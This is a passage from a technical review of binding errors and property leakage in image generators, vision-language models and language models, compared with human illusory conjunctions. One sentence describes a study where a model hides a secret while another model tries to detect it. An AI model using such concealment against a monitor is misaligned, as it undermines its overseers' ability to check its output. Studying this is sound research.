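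SynGen was also less effective on harder prompts. On prompts with up to three modifiers per object, such as "a blue furry spotted bird", it reduced misplaced properties from 30.4% to 19.5%. On captions of ordinary photographs, it reduced them from 27.2% to 14.4%, but the share of missing objects fell only from 36.6% to 34.4%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, avoided mixing in the encoder by encoding each phrase separately. At every step, the generator estimates the noise once without a prompt and once for each phrase, and combines the estimates:

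*ε̂* = *ε*(*x*) + Σ *wᵢ*[*ε*(*x* | *cᵢ*) − *ε*(*x*)]

Here *x* is the unfinished image, *cᵢ* is a phrase and *wᵢ* is its weight. "Blue" can no longer affect the vector for "apple", because the encoder processes each phrase separately. The method beat the best alternative by 24 percentage points at placing three objects at given coordinates in simple computer-generated scenes. But ordinary prompts don't include coordinates, so "a red apple" and "a blue cup" both apply to the whole picture, and nothing in the formula confines them to separate areas.

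### Do current generators still make these mistakes?

With simple prompts, they rarely do, although the usual scores suggest otherwise. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) introduces a generator of that name and reports its scores on GenEval, next to those of an OpenAI model from 2025:

| GenEval category | GPT Image 1 (high quality) | Nucleus-Image |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.92 | 0.95 |
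| Counting | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Colour of one object | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Overall | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Both did worst at giving two objects the right colours. However, GenEval's automatic scorer makes many mistakes with modern images. For example, it uses CLIP to identify colours and can misjudge an object with holes because the background shows through. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people check the images. The scorer accepted 75.4% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while people accepted 93.1%. When the generator received more detailed versions of the prompts, people accepted 96.7%. Colouring two objects is one of six categories of similar size, so even if all the remaining failures had been in that category, the generator would have got about 80% of its prompts right.

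*EPIC* (2026) later found the same problem when it had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 images that GenEval's scorer had rejected. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct, including some rejected for their colours. The 0.61 and 0.71 in the table are therefore probably too low, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Longer prompts don't necessarily bring the error back. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) tested four commercial generators on the 48 most complex descriptions from a collection of about 7,000 captioned photographs. The two best, Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2, scored 84.8 and 82.3 out of 100. The graders had a separate category for properties on the wrong object, but these two generators lost points mainly for drawing the wrong number of things or distorted shapes. Given a description of a green mailbox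 shaped like a car, with black and yellow tyres, FLUX.2 got all the colours right but drew a mailbox that didn't look like a car. However, the descriptions came from real photographs, so their colours were mostly typical of the objects.

Kamath and colleagues made their own prompts harder by combining things at random, as in "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Each of the 800 prompts has between three and ten elements (objects, properties, numbers and relations). The best of eight generators got every element right in only 35.8% of cases. A generator can score this low while getting most elements right. If every element had the same independent 84% chance of being right, the score would be about 36%. Most of the errors involved numbers and relations.

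It is hard to judge how well the leading generators of late 2026 handle binding alone. T2I-CompBench++ would be ideal for testing this because it scores colour, texture and shape separately, according to *Infinity and Beyond* (2025), but there seem to be no published results for these generators. *FiRe* (2026) reports that GenEval++ puts more emphasis on difficult binding than GenEval does. *SANEval* (2026) still lists binding with several objects among the weaknesses of current systems.

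In the test by Hu and colleagues, the category closest to this problem is long-range consistency, which includes keeping the right hats, clothes and rings on the characters in a comic strip. Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in 24.4% of these tasks and GPT-Image-2.5 in 9.8%. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that draws by writing a program, did so in only 30.0%. A program can set the colour of each object explicitly, so leakage should hardly ever occur in GPT-6 Astra's drawings, which suggests that most failures on these tasks probably have other causes.

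Leakage is easier to find in systems that also generate sound. In *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models*, Polaczek, Kraicer and colleagues (2026) asked the open model LTX-2 for a silent pirate with a talking parrot on his shoulder. The pirate took on some of the parrot's appearance and did the talking too. Correcting how the text influenced the picture and the sound restored the pirate's appearance, but he kept talking. Correcting the link between sound and picture gave the parrot its voice, but the pirate still looked partly like a parrot. Fixing the video required both corrections. The researchers attribute the error to a learned association between speech and human faces that overrides the prompt. The white stop sign that turns red is a similar case, so a property seems most likely to end up on the wrong object when that object usually has it.

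### Is leakage a kind of property interpretation?

People also move properties from one concept to another, as when they imagine a "robin snake" with a red breast. When an image generator draws a golden fish beside an ingot, the error seems to come from a similar process, so research on conceptual combination might have predicted it.

Image generators' errors resemble human conceptual combination in some ways. People transfer a property when the other concept has a place for it, as with "feather luggage". Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg chose modifiers that would suit both objects, and they suggest that the model applied "gold" to the fish because the prompt didn't specify the fish's colour. Both errors they studied became rare when prompts were more specific. For instance, "A fruit bat is flying over a stadium" produced only the animal kind of bat.

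The leaked property also changes to suit its new object. For example, DALL-E 2 drew something like a goldfish rather than a fish cast in metal. Similarly, people sometimes interpret a phrase as a familiar object, such as a pencil case for "bed pencil".

Similarity may also matter in both cases, since the dual-process account predicts more transfer between similar things. Polaczek and colleagues cite research that explains leakage as the result of blending between objects that look alike. Their example is the prompt "a striped cat next to a spotted dog", which often produces a striped dog or a spotted cat.

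But every theory of property interpretation starts from a phrase in which one noun modifies another. The grammar of "robin snake" invites people to change the snake. The grammar of "a robin and a snake" doesn't, and people presumably just imagine two animals. No theory of how people interpret the first phrase implies that they would give the snake a red breast in the second. (People do sometimes see a colour on the wrong object when they glimpse a display, but that is an error of perception, not of interpretation.)

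Attributes also leak onto things the prompt doesn't mention. In one image for "a spiky bowl and a green cat", the spikes appeared on a plant. When Mazur and colleagues amplified the stray red features, the surroundings turned red more than twice as often as the blue object did. Overlapping attention maps easily explain a red background, but a theory about combining two concepts can explain little about it, since the prompt contains no second concept for the colour to combine with.

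The similarities have simpler explanations too. Cats and dogs have similar vectors, so their maps should overlap more, whether or not the model compares their dimensions. A generator that has learned from many pictures of goldfish may draw one whenever "gold" and "fish" occur in the same prompt. Finally, SynGen reduced leakage just by keeping the words' areas of influence apart, without changing what the model had learned about any concept.

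So research on conceptual combination predicts at most where properties will end up if they leak from one object to another, not that they will leak, and even the first prediction is untested. One test would be to compare "a fish and a gold ingot" with "a snail and a gold ingot". Both animals could be gold, but only "goldfish" is a familiar word. If the snail turned gold about as often as the fish, familiarity with goldfish couldn't be the reason. A third prompt, "a grey snail and a gold ingot", would show whether stating the snail's colour keeps it from turning gold.

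Another test would use the same nouns with and without "and". A person asked to draw "a zebra street" might draw a striped street with no zebra, but would draw "a zebra and a street" as two separate things. A generator that produced much the same picture for both would not be using the grammar that makes property interpretation possible. If it drew the two prompts differently but still put some stripes on the street in the second, it would have a process that resembles human conceptual combination, along with another that interferes with it.

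## Do models' binding errors resemble human ones?

People also match colours to the wrong objects when they have only a moment to look. In 1982 the psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed people three coloured letters with black digits beside them. According to *Demystifying visual awareness*, people had to name the digits first and then report the position, colour and identity of the letters. They often combined the colour of one letter with the shape of another, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction. Someone shown a green square and a red circle, for instance, might report a red square.

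Treisman explained these errors with feature integration theory. According to *Attention and binding in visual working memory*, the theory holds that the visual system first analyses colours and shapes separately, then binds the features at whatever location a person attends to. *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019) adds that until attention reaches an object, its features can be swapped with those of other objects. Distraction should therefore cause more errors, and *Ignoring versus updating in working memory* reports that it often does. According to *Parallel Distractor Rejection as a Binding Mechanism in Search*, patients with damage to both parietal lobes, which help to direct attention, frequently combine features wrongly.

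*Demystifying visual awareness* offers a different explanation, that naming the digits and the letters is too complex to do all at once. It also points out that the researchers adjusted how long the display stayed visible. Illusory conjunctions appear only at intermediate difficulty, because people make no errors when the task is too easy and guess when it is too hard.

### Why shared features cause confusion

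The binding problem is the question of how a system that represents features separately keeps track of which ones belong together. A system with one unit for each of eight colours and one for each of eight shapes can describe 64 kinds of object with 16 units, and anything it learns about red things also applies to red shapes it has never seen. But a green square beside a red circle activates the same four units as a red square beside a green circle.

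A system with a separate unit for each of the 64 combinations wouldn't confuse the two scenes. But it would need four times as many units, and it couldn't apply what it learned about red squares to red circles. Researchers call this scheme conjunctive and the 16-unit scheme compositional, here meaning only that it reuses the same features in different combinations.

A compositional system can avoid the confusion by attending to one object at a time. While it attends only to the circle, only "red" and "circle" are active, so it has no other object's features to mix them up with. This takes longer because the system has to process each object in turn.

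### Search, counting and description

Vision-language models may make errors on crowded images for the same reason that people do when they only glance at them. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

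One task was visual search, which psychologists have used for decades to study binding. People find a green circle among red circles about equally fast however many red circles there are. They take longer to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, and longer still with each extra letter, because neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target. Campbell and colleagues gave the models both kinds of display, with 4 to 50 distractors and no target in half the images. The models were always right when colour alone marked the target. When they needed both colour and shape, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. Images of three-dimensional objects gave the same pattern, so the number of objects can't be the only cause.

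The vision-language models also had to count objects. People can judge the number of objects at a glance up to a limit somewhere between four and six; beyond that they have to count. The models were very accurate with up to five objects, but their accuracy dropped sharply with six or more. Four image generators (Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3, and Google's Parti and Muse) showed a similar limit when asked to draw a given number of animals or foods. The vision-language models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were alike. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects, which overlap more in the model's representation.

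In the last of these tasks, the models had to list every object in a scene. The researchers measured the risk of confusion by counting feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because two are green and two are triangles. A model that loses track of the bindings might report a yellow X. Adding a red star to the scene creates no new triplet, because it shares no features with the other objects. Adding a real yellow X instead raises the count from one to four, because any three of the four objects now form a triplet.

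Each scene contained 8 to 15 objects. The researchers counted the edits needed to turn a model's list into the correct one. Errors increased with both the number of triplets and the number of objects. The image generators also made more errors when the scenes they had to draw contained more triplets.

### Are these errors illusory conjunctions?

Some of the models' apparent binding errors may not be binding errors, because the edit count doesn't separate reporting a yellow X that isn't there from skipping an object or listing it twice. The researchers varied the number of triplets by changing how many different colours and shapes a scene contained, so scenes with many triplets also had more objects that looked alike, which are easier to skip or repeat. Triplets are also an imperfect measure of the risk of binding errors, since a green square and a red circle, the standard example of a display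 that produces illusory conjunctions, can't form a triplet.

The counting result has a similar problem. If every object is a red circle, swapping their colours changes nothing. But the model could lose its place, because the prompt required it to describe each object before giving the total, and a list of ten identical descriptions is easy to get wrong.

In visual search, an error can be a miss (failing to report a target that is there) or a false alarm (reporting one that isn't), and only a false alarm could be an illusory conjunction. Campbell and colleagues report overall accuracy, which combines the two. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, separated them in a similar task, a search for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. The errors were overwhelmingly misses. With 32 letters, GPT-4o fell to chance because it failed to find the red T.

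In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) tested three small Google models that answered without reasoning first. When the models looked for a yellow square among 256 yellow circles and blue squares, they reported one in more than half of the images that had none. In other conditions, the same models almost always answered "absent". With one set of three-dimensional objects, they missed up to 79% of the targets but made almost no errors when the target was absent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models default to one answer when a display becomes too complex. The false alarms look like illusory conjunctions, but a default of "present" would produce them whether or not the models had combined features wrongly.

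A better test would look at which wrong objects a model reports. Suppose a scene contains yellow things and Xs but nothing purple. If the model reports false yellow Xs much more often than false purple Xs, it is probably recombining features from the scene. If it reports both about equally often, it is guessing.

### People and models on the same displays

Zhang and colleagues also tested 1,250 people on their displays, which covered nine kinds of search, each with flat objects and with three-dimensional ones. Across these 18 conditions, the models' error rates correlated at 0.82 with people's error rates and at 0.91 with people's response times. That is a close match, but as they acknowledge, displays that are hard for people might be hard for any system, however it works.

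One comparison avoids this problem. In one condition, half the distractors were yellow circles and half were blue squares. In another, the distractors were more varied, split equally among yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles. With 128 objects, someone who ignores everything blue has 42 yellow circles to rule out in the second condition, instead of 64. This condition was easier for people but harder for the models. People, unlike the models, probably narrowed the search by colour first.

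Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison with hurried people in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*. They limited how long 90 people could see each display, to 1.5 seconds for example, so that people would make errors too. People and models had to say which quarter of the image contained the target. When the target digit differed from the others in colour, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, however many distractors there were. When it had to tell a 2 from rotated 5s, or find a particular combination of colour and digit, its accuracy fell with more distractors. People showed the same contrast. However, the resemblance depends on the model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost a little accuracy with more distractors even when colour marked the target, and Llama 3.2 90B did poorly throughout.

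### Do the errors show that models reuse features?

Campbell and colleagues argue that losing track of which colour goes with which shape, though it looks like a failure of compositionality, is evidence for a form of it. A model with a separate representation for each combination would have no interference between objects, and therefore no binding problem. Since the models do have this problem, they must use compositional representations, perhaps because their huge and varied training data forced them to generalise.

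The weak point is the claim that separate representations can't interfere. If each unit in the 64-unit system also responded a little to similar objects, a green square and a red circle would both partly activate the unit for a red square. Together they might activate it enough to cause a false report. The system could therefore produce illusory conjunctions even though it has no separate units for colour or shape.

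Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, show mathematically that limits on handling several items can arise without compositional representations. In their simplest model, a system treats two items as similar if they lie within a certain distance of each other, and can't tell anything finer. Let *b* be the share of all possible items that lie within that distance of a given item. The system sees two items and then a third, called the probe. If the probe is identical to one of the two, the chance of correctly identifying which is

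1 − *b*/2

If the probe is a new item and the system has to judge which of the two it is closer to, the chance of success is

½ + *b* − *b*²

provided that the items are evenly spread. When *b* is tiny, the system identifies items perfectly but can only guess which one a new item resembles. As *b* rises to ½, generalisation improves from 50% to 75%, while identification falls from 100% to 75%. Beyond that both get worse. With *n* items to choose from, the chance of identifying the right one is

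(1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ) / (*nb*)

At *b* = ½, this gives 47% for four items and 25% for eight, so a system that generalises well should have trouble with many objects at once.

In a network trained on pictures of birds, Nurisso and colleagues found the predicted trade-off. The more the training rewarded judgements of how closely species are related, the worse the network became at identifying them. The formula doesn't obviously explain the sudden drop at six objects, though. If *b* is small enough to give 95% success with five items, success with ten is still about 89%. (Counting is also a different task from matching a probe.)

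In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that models reuse features. They showed the open model Qwen2.5-VL single letters in 16 combinations of colour and shape, and compared its internal vectors. If the model reuses features, its vector for a red L should be more similar to those for a red T or a green L than to the one for a green T. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with this pattern, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if every combination were equally different from every other.

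The second figure doesn't mean that the model is partly conjunctive. In both patterns, an object is most similar to itself. If the calculation includes those cases, and sharing one feature counts as half similarity, a perfectly compositional model would also score 0.63 on the conjunctive pattern. But the test doesn't rule out the imaginary system whose 64 units respond to similar objects, because that system would produce the compositional pattern too. Another of their results is slight evidence against it. After training to search for six combinations, such as a red L, Qwen2.5-VL was almost perfect at finding single targets that combined the colours and shapes in new ways, although it had probably seen most of these combinations in its original training.

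Taken together, this makes it likely that the models reuse features. The binding errors themselves add little to the case.

### Where the links get lost

A model could fail because it never records which features belong together, or because it records this and then doesn't use it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, separate the two by defining binding information, which is how much a model's vectors reveal about which objects are in an image:

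*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

*O* lists all possible objects with a yes or no for each, and *Z* is the model's vectors. *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the list before seeing the vectors, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. To estimate the remaining uncertainty, the researchers train a small separate network, called a probe, to predict the list from the vectors.

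Each image contained 18 coloured shapes chosen from 64 possible ones, and the initial uncertainty was 39.9 bits. DINOv2, a vision model, produces one vector that summarises the whole image and another for each patch of it. The summary vector contained 19.4 bits of binding information, or 48.5% of the total. The patch vectors together contained 36.8 bits, or 92.2%.

The summary vector also shows that reusing features needn't destroy the links between them. A probe that could only add up the numbers in the vector recovered 5.7 bits, while one that could also multiply pairs of them recovered 17.9. When the second probe had to reuse the same weights for everything red, everything square and so on, it recovered only 2.4 fewer bits. So the vector seems to represent a red square by combining information about red with information about squares. This falls between the two schemes that Campbell and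 colleagues contrast.

Vision-language models usually receive the patch vectors, so nearly all the binding information should be available to them. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) also finds that vision models keep binding information about particular places in cluttered images. But Huang and colleagues point out that a probe can find information the model never uses. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) cites evidence that language models do fail to extract information that the vision encoder provides.

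Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced how one model, Qwen2-VL, uses the information. The model saw a grid of objects and a caption that described all but one of them, and had to describe the missing one. It did this in two stages:

1. In its middle layers, the model works out where the missing object is. The researchers call this internal marker of location a position ID.
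2. In later layers, it uses the position ID to look up the colour and shape at that location.

To check this, the researchers swapped the model's internal position information for two objects and asked for the colour of one of them. In 93 to 99% of cases, it gave the colour of the other. This is one of the closer parallels with feature integration theory, in which location also binds an object's features together.

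Position IDs were weaker when objects shared colours and shapes. The researchers then replaced the weak position ID with an average of the position IDs from images where the objects had little in common and the missing object was in the same place. The table shows the share of missing objects the model described correctly.

| Grid | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, position ID replaced |
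|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

Replacing the position ID recovered about half the lost accuracy, so poor position IDs do cause errors. But the replacement also gave the model the missing object's location. Some of the errors it fixed may therefore not have been binding errors, because the model may have correctly described the wrong object.

### One object at a time

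If interference between objects causes the errors, showing a model fewer objects at once should reduce them. Campbell and colleagues tested this with visual analogies. The model saw a pair of objects and had to choose which of two other pairs was related in the same way, such as having the same shape but different colours. Putting each pair in its own image raised GPT-4V's accuracy from 91% to 99%, and its accuracy at listing all the objects' features from 85% to 100%.

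Gemini's results don't fit this explanation. Even when the pairs shared an image, it listed all the features correctly but solved only 56% of the analogies. Putting the pairs in separate images raised this only to 60%, so its difficulty must have been mostly with the analogies themselves.

Haputhanthri and colleagues instead had models point to objects one at a time by writing each object's coordinates. Molmo, an open model already trained to do this, attended to each object in turn as it wrote, although nobody had trained its attention to do so. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model became more likely to write the other object's coordinates, which shows that attention guides the pointing.

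They also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, one that answered directly and one that pointed to each object and described it before answering. Both learned to find a single target among 50 letters. When the display contained more targets, which should make the task easier, only the pointing version still did well. The difference was larger for counting. After training on images with up to ten objects, the direct version scored 0% on images with 11 to 15, while the pointing version did well.

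The counting result is less impressive than it looks. The direct version was never trained on a correct answer above ten, so it may have learned not to give one. The pointing version numbered the objects as it went, so it could take the total from the last number. Numbering can't fully explain the pointing version's advantage, however, because a version that numbered and described the objects but wrote dots in place of coordinates did worse. Writing the coordinates just before each description worked best, which suggests that locating an object helps the model describe it.

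Haputhanthri and colleagues argue that a model trained to answer directly can only learn shortcuts that fail on new displays. Burden and colleagues' results suggest that this claim is too strong. They trained GPT-4o to give direct answers in searches with up to 49 distractors, and its accuracy also improved in searches with 50 to 99. It still did worse than in searches where colour alone marked the target. The training may have taught GPT-4o a better way to search without removing the interference.

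### How do newer models do?

They do much better at search. Wick tested models released up to mid-2026 on the search for a red T. The table shows their accuracy with 32 letters, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Each figure comes from only 50 images, so reasoning helped Sonnet with just four of them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also counted black Ts among black Ls correctly 97% and 99% of the time. But there were never more than four Ts, so this doesn't show whether accuracy still drops at six objects. There seem to be no published results for current models on scenes with many feature triplets, or on any of these tasks for models released since Wick's tests.

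Wick counted the tokens the models wrote while reasoning, as a substitute for reaction times. When colour alone marked the target, GPT-5.5 wrote about the same amount regardless of the number of letters. When the target was marked by a combination of features, it wrote about five more tokens for each extra letter if the target was present and about three more if it was absent. People, by contrast, slow down more when the target is absent, by about 26 milliseconds per item compared with about 9 when it is present, because they have to check more of the display before ruling it out.

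Wick treats this reversal as an important difference between models and people, but it didn't appear in Wick's other letter search, for a black T among black Ls. In that search, GPT-5.5 wrote 12.5 extra tokens per letter when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present, a ratio close to the human one.

Claude Opus 4.8 is harder to compare with people. It found the T among the Ls without error at every display size while writing only three or four tokens, so if it searched the letters one at a time, it didn't do so in words. It also failed at a task people find easy. When asked whether a display of vertical bars contained a tilted one, it wrongly answered yes for 49 of 100 images.

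### What would it mean to hurry a model?

People make binding errors when they are rushed or distracted, and mostly stop making them when they can look again. To show the same pattern, a model would need one condition that corresponds to a glance and another that corresponds to a careful look.

A model answering immediately is the obvious counterpart of a person glancing. Zhang and colleagues tested models this way. Campbell and colleagues instead prompted models to describe each object first in the search and counting tasks, which is closer to asking a person to take their time. The models still made errors, so if they had a human-like problem, describing the objects wasn't enough to solve it. Perhaps the models wrote one description at a time without attending to one object at a time. The pointing experiments support this, since coordinates helped more than descriptions alone.

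A model may reason at length about an image without extracting anything new from it. Zooming in on part of the image, or splitting it up as Campbell and colleagues did, is closer to what attention does for people. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* describes attention as restricting the area that the visual system processes at any moment. A good test would give a model the same displays under three conditions: an immediate answer, a long answer based on the whole image, and an answer after examining one region at a time. If the model's errors are like human ones, false combinations should be common in the first condition and rare in the third. The second condition would show whether longer reasoning helps even when the model doesn't look at the image again.

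The objects should have arbitrary colours. Reuther and colleagues suggest that knowledge such as "grass is green" may help people keep features together in everyday life. A model could likewise get a green lawn and a yellow banana right without binding any colours to objects.

The analogy is weaker for image generators. A generator works from a description whose grammar indicates which colour belongs to which object, rather than from a scene it has to report, and some of its errors begin in the text encoder. Giving a diffusion model more steps wouldn't make it handle one object at a time, because it normally draws on the whole prompt at every step. Separating the image regions that the words influence, as SynGen does, comes closer to handling objects separately.

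People can easily draw "a green square and a red circle" after reading the phrase, though they might mix up the colours if they saw the shapes only briefly. Errors in memory might be a fairer comparison. When people recall several objects, they sometimes report a feature of the wrong one, as *Ignoring versus updating in working memory* describes. If people heard a description of eight coloured objects once and then drew them, they would probably put some colours in the wrong places. Nobody seems to have compared such drawings with a generator's. Doing so would show whether both mostly swap colours between objects, or whether only the generator copies a colour onto a second object while keeping it on the first, as Stable Diffusion often did.

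## Do language models leak and misassign properties too?

OpenAI's GPT-4o completed the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". This leakage doesn't contradict the prompt, but a favourite colour should have little to do with a job. A binding error gets a stated fact wrong, for instance by giving Bob the yellow hat when the text says it is Alice's. Leakage and binding errors are hard to tell apart in a picture of a golden fish, but researchers can measure each separately in text. Language models are quite prone to leakage, but the larger ones rarely make binding errors when the text involves only two people.

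### Irrelevant words that affect the answer

*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) named the first failure semantic leakage. GPT-4o also gave eucalyptus leaves as the favourite food of a man who likes koalas, and "Stayin' Alive" as a doctor's favourite song. The literal meaning of an idiom can leak too. One prompt described a woman who "got cold feet" about speaking and stayed at home a day later because she had hurt part of her body. GPT-4o said she had hurt her ankle, much as DALL-E 2 drew both a baseball bat and the animal.

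The researchers wrote 109 prompts like these and gave each one a control without the irrelevant concept, such as "His favorite food is". A separate model then measured how close in meaning each completion was to the concept (here, "koalas"). The Leak-Rate is the percentage of cases in which the completion of the full prompt was closer than the control's, with ties counting as half. If the irrelevant concepts had no effect on the completions, the Leak-Rate would be about 50%.

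All 13 models scored higher than that. GPT-4o's Leak-Rate was 70%, 77% or 85%, depending on which of three methods measured the similarity. Two people who compared Llama 3 70B's completions without knowing the purpose got 67%, slightly below the 71 to 77% from the automatic methods.

These rates make leakage sound more common than it is. If a share *L* of completions leak and the rest could fall either way, the Leak-Rate is

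*L* + (1 − *L*)/2

so a rate of 67% means that about a third of the completions leak. The researchers also chose concepts with strong associations. But leakage isn't confined to one-line completions or to English. Asked for a recipe to cook in a blue pan, GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes, and it set a story about a child named Coral by the sea. In Chinese, Hebrew and prompts that mixed either one with English, people's judgements put its Leak-Rate between 71% and 78%.

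A low Leak-Rate isn't always a good sign. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the smallest generally leaked least. However, that model often continued different prompts in the same way, for example by putting a tree in the yard whatever the colour of the house. The model with 3 billion parameters had some of the highest rates, largely because it repeated words from the prompt, such as when it put tangerine orange candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing.

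Leakage can also cross from one person to another. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this with prompts that link a concept to one person and then ask about another, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models tested (eight small open ones and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. This looks like a binding error, but it could happen even when the model correctly links koalas to Henry. A researcher could check by asking the model who likes koalas. If it answers "Henry" but still gives eucalyptus as Michael's favorite food, it has leaked without misassigning anything.

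The same study found that leakage can produce gender stereotypes. When models guessed the gender of someone who had merely come across a concept associated with women, for example by walking past a cosmetics store, the share of "female" answers rose from 14% to 35%. Averaged over all the concepts, including those associated with men, the shift was 73% as large as when the person engaged with the concept, for example by shopping at the store. Some of these prompts contain a little information about gender, since people who receive an email about nursing courses are probably more often women, but walking past a shop is much weaker evidence.

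Telling a model to avoid a concept only partly works. According to *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), such instructions removed nearly all explicit mentions of the concept, but the text stayed closer to it in meaning than when the prompt didn't mention the concept at all. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a model has to hide a secret while writing about something else and another model tries to detect it. Tone can also leak. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) uses the term "expression leakage" for cases where irrelevant emotional wording changes the mood of the output.

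### Is this semantic priming?

People show a related effect called semantic priming. For example, they recognise "nurse" as a word faster if they have just read "doctor", which psychologists often explain by spreading activation. A model that learned its associations from human writing might well have similar ones. Gonen and colleagues note the similarity but leave studying it to future work.

The likeness is limited because priming experiments mostly measure how fast people react to a word the experimenter chose, whereas leakage affects what the model writes. Someone who has just read "yellow" may recognise "banana" slightly sooner without concluding that a man drives a school bus. Priming also doesn't explain why models leak more after training to follow instructions. By one measure, this training raised the Leak-Rate of Llama 3 8B from 70% to 78%. Gonen and colleagues suspect that it rewards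 less generic answers, which could favour "eucalyptus" over "pizza".

Nobody seems to have measured a human Leak-Rate. The people in the original study judged completions but didn't write any. If they had, they would probably have scored above 50% too, because readers assume that a writer mentions koalas for a reason, just as they expect to hear something distinctive about peeled apples.

That assumption could also explain the result with Henry and Michael. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models aren't just building a profile of one person. This seems right, but the models could still be guessing how a writer who brings up koalas would continue. A fair test would have people and models complete the same prompts, sometimes with a note that the two sentences come from unrelated texts. If the note reduced leakage in people but not in models, the models' leakage would look more like automatic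 association than a reasonable guess about the writer.

### How a model keeps track of who has what

After reading "Alice has the hat. Bob has the lamp", a language model must have some way of telling whose object is whose. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this with tags, which they call binding IDs:

1. As the model reads, it adds one tag to its vectors for "Alice" and "hat" and another to its vectors for "Bob" and "lamp".
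2. When a question mentions Alice, the model looks for the object whose tag matches hers.
3. It answers with that object.

The tags are also vectors. If *f*(hat) is the part of the vector that represents a hat and *b*(1) is the tag for the first object, the full vector is *f*(hat) + *b*(1). Feng and Steinhardt couldn't observe the tags directly, but could estimate the difference between two of them. Over many prompts, they averaged the vectors for the first object and those for the second separately, then subtracted the first average from the second. The parts representing the objects cancelled out, leaving *b*(2) − *b*(1). Adding this difference to the hat's vector and subtracting it from the lamp's swaps their tags without changing the text.

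The table shows what should happen to Alice and Bob, and the accuracy of LLaMA 30B in the actual experiment, which used people and the countries they live in. Accuracy means agreement with the original text.

| Tags swapped | Alice | Bob | Hat | Lamp | What does Alice have? | LLaMA's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | hat | 99–100% |
| Objects | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | lamp | 0–3% |
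| People | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | lamp | 0–1% |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | hat | 97–99% |

The last row is the most convincing because a second swap restored the right answers. If the swaps had merely damaged the vectors, the second would have done more damage. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also seem to be general-purpose. In a task with three people and three countries, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for that task's own tags and 33% for guessing. However, in a multiple-choice task, a related model stored each option's letter in the vector for the option, without a tag.

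Later work suggests that the tags mostly record the order in which entities are mentioned. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a direction in the vectors that tracks this order, and moving an entity's vector along it made the model give that entity a different property. A single number isn't enough when each person has several properties, such as a birthplace and a current home. For these cases, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a grid with one index for the person and another for the relation. Moving a vector from one cell to another changes the model's answer.

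### When the list gets longer

Feng and Steinhardt also noticed that a model confuses two tags that are too similar. When they moved one tag close to the other, accuracy with two pairs fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Long lists should therefore cause errors if their tags have to be close together.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found such a problem in lists of 20 groups, and also found that models don't rely on order alone. They distinguish three cues:

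- **Positional:** the answer is in the second clause.
- **Lexical:** the answer is in the clause about Ann.
- **Reflexive:** the answer is the word "pie" itself, to which an earlier layer has already set up a pointer.

The reflexive cue is needed because a word's vector in these models can't include anything from later words. In "Ann loves pie", the vector for "Ann" contains nothing about pie, so the model can't answer "Who loves pie?" by searching for a person marked with "pie".

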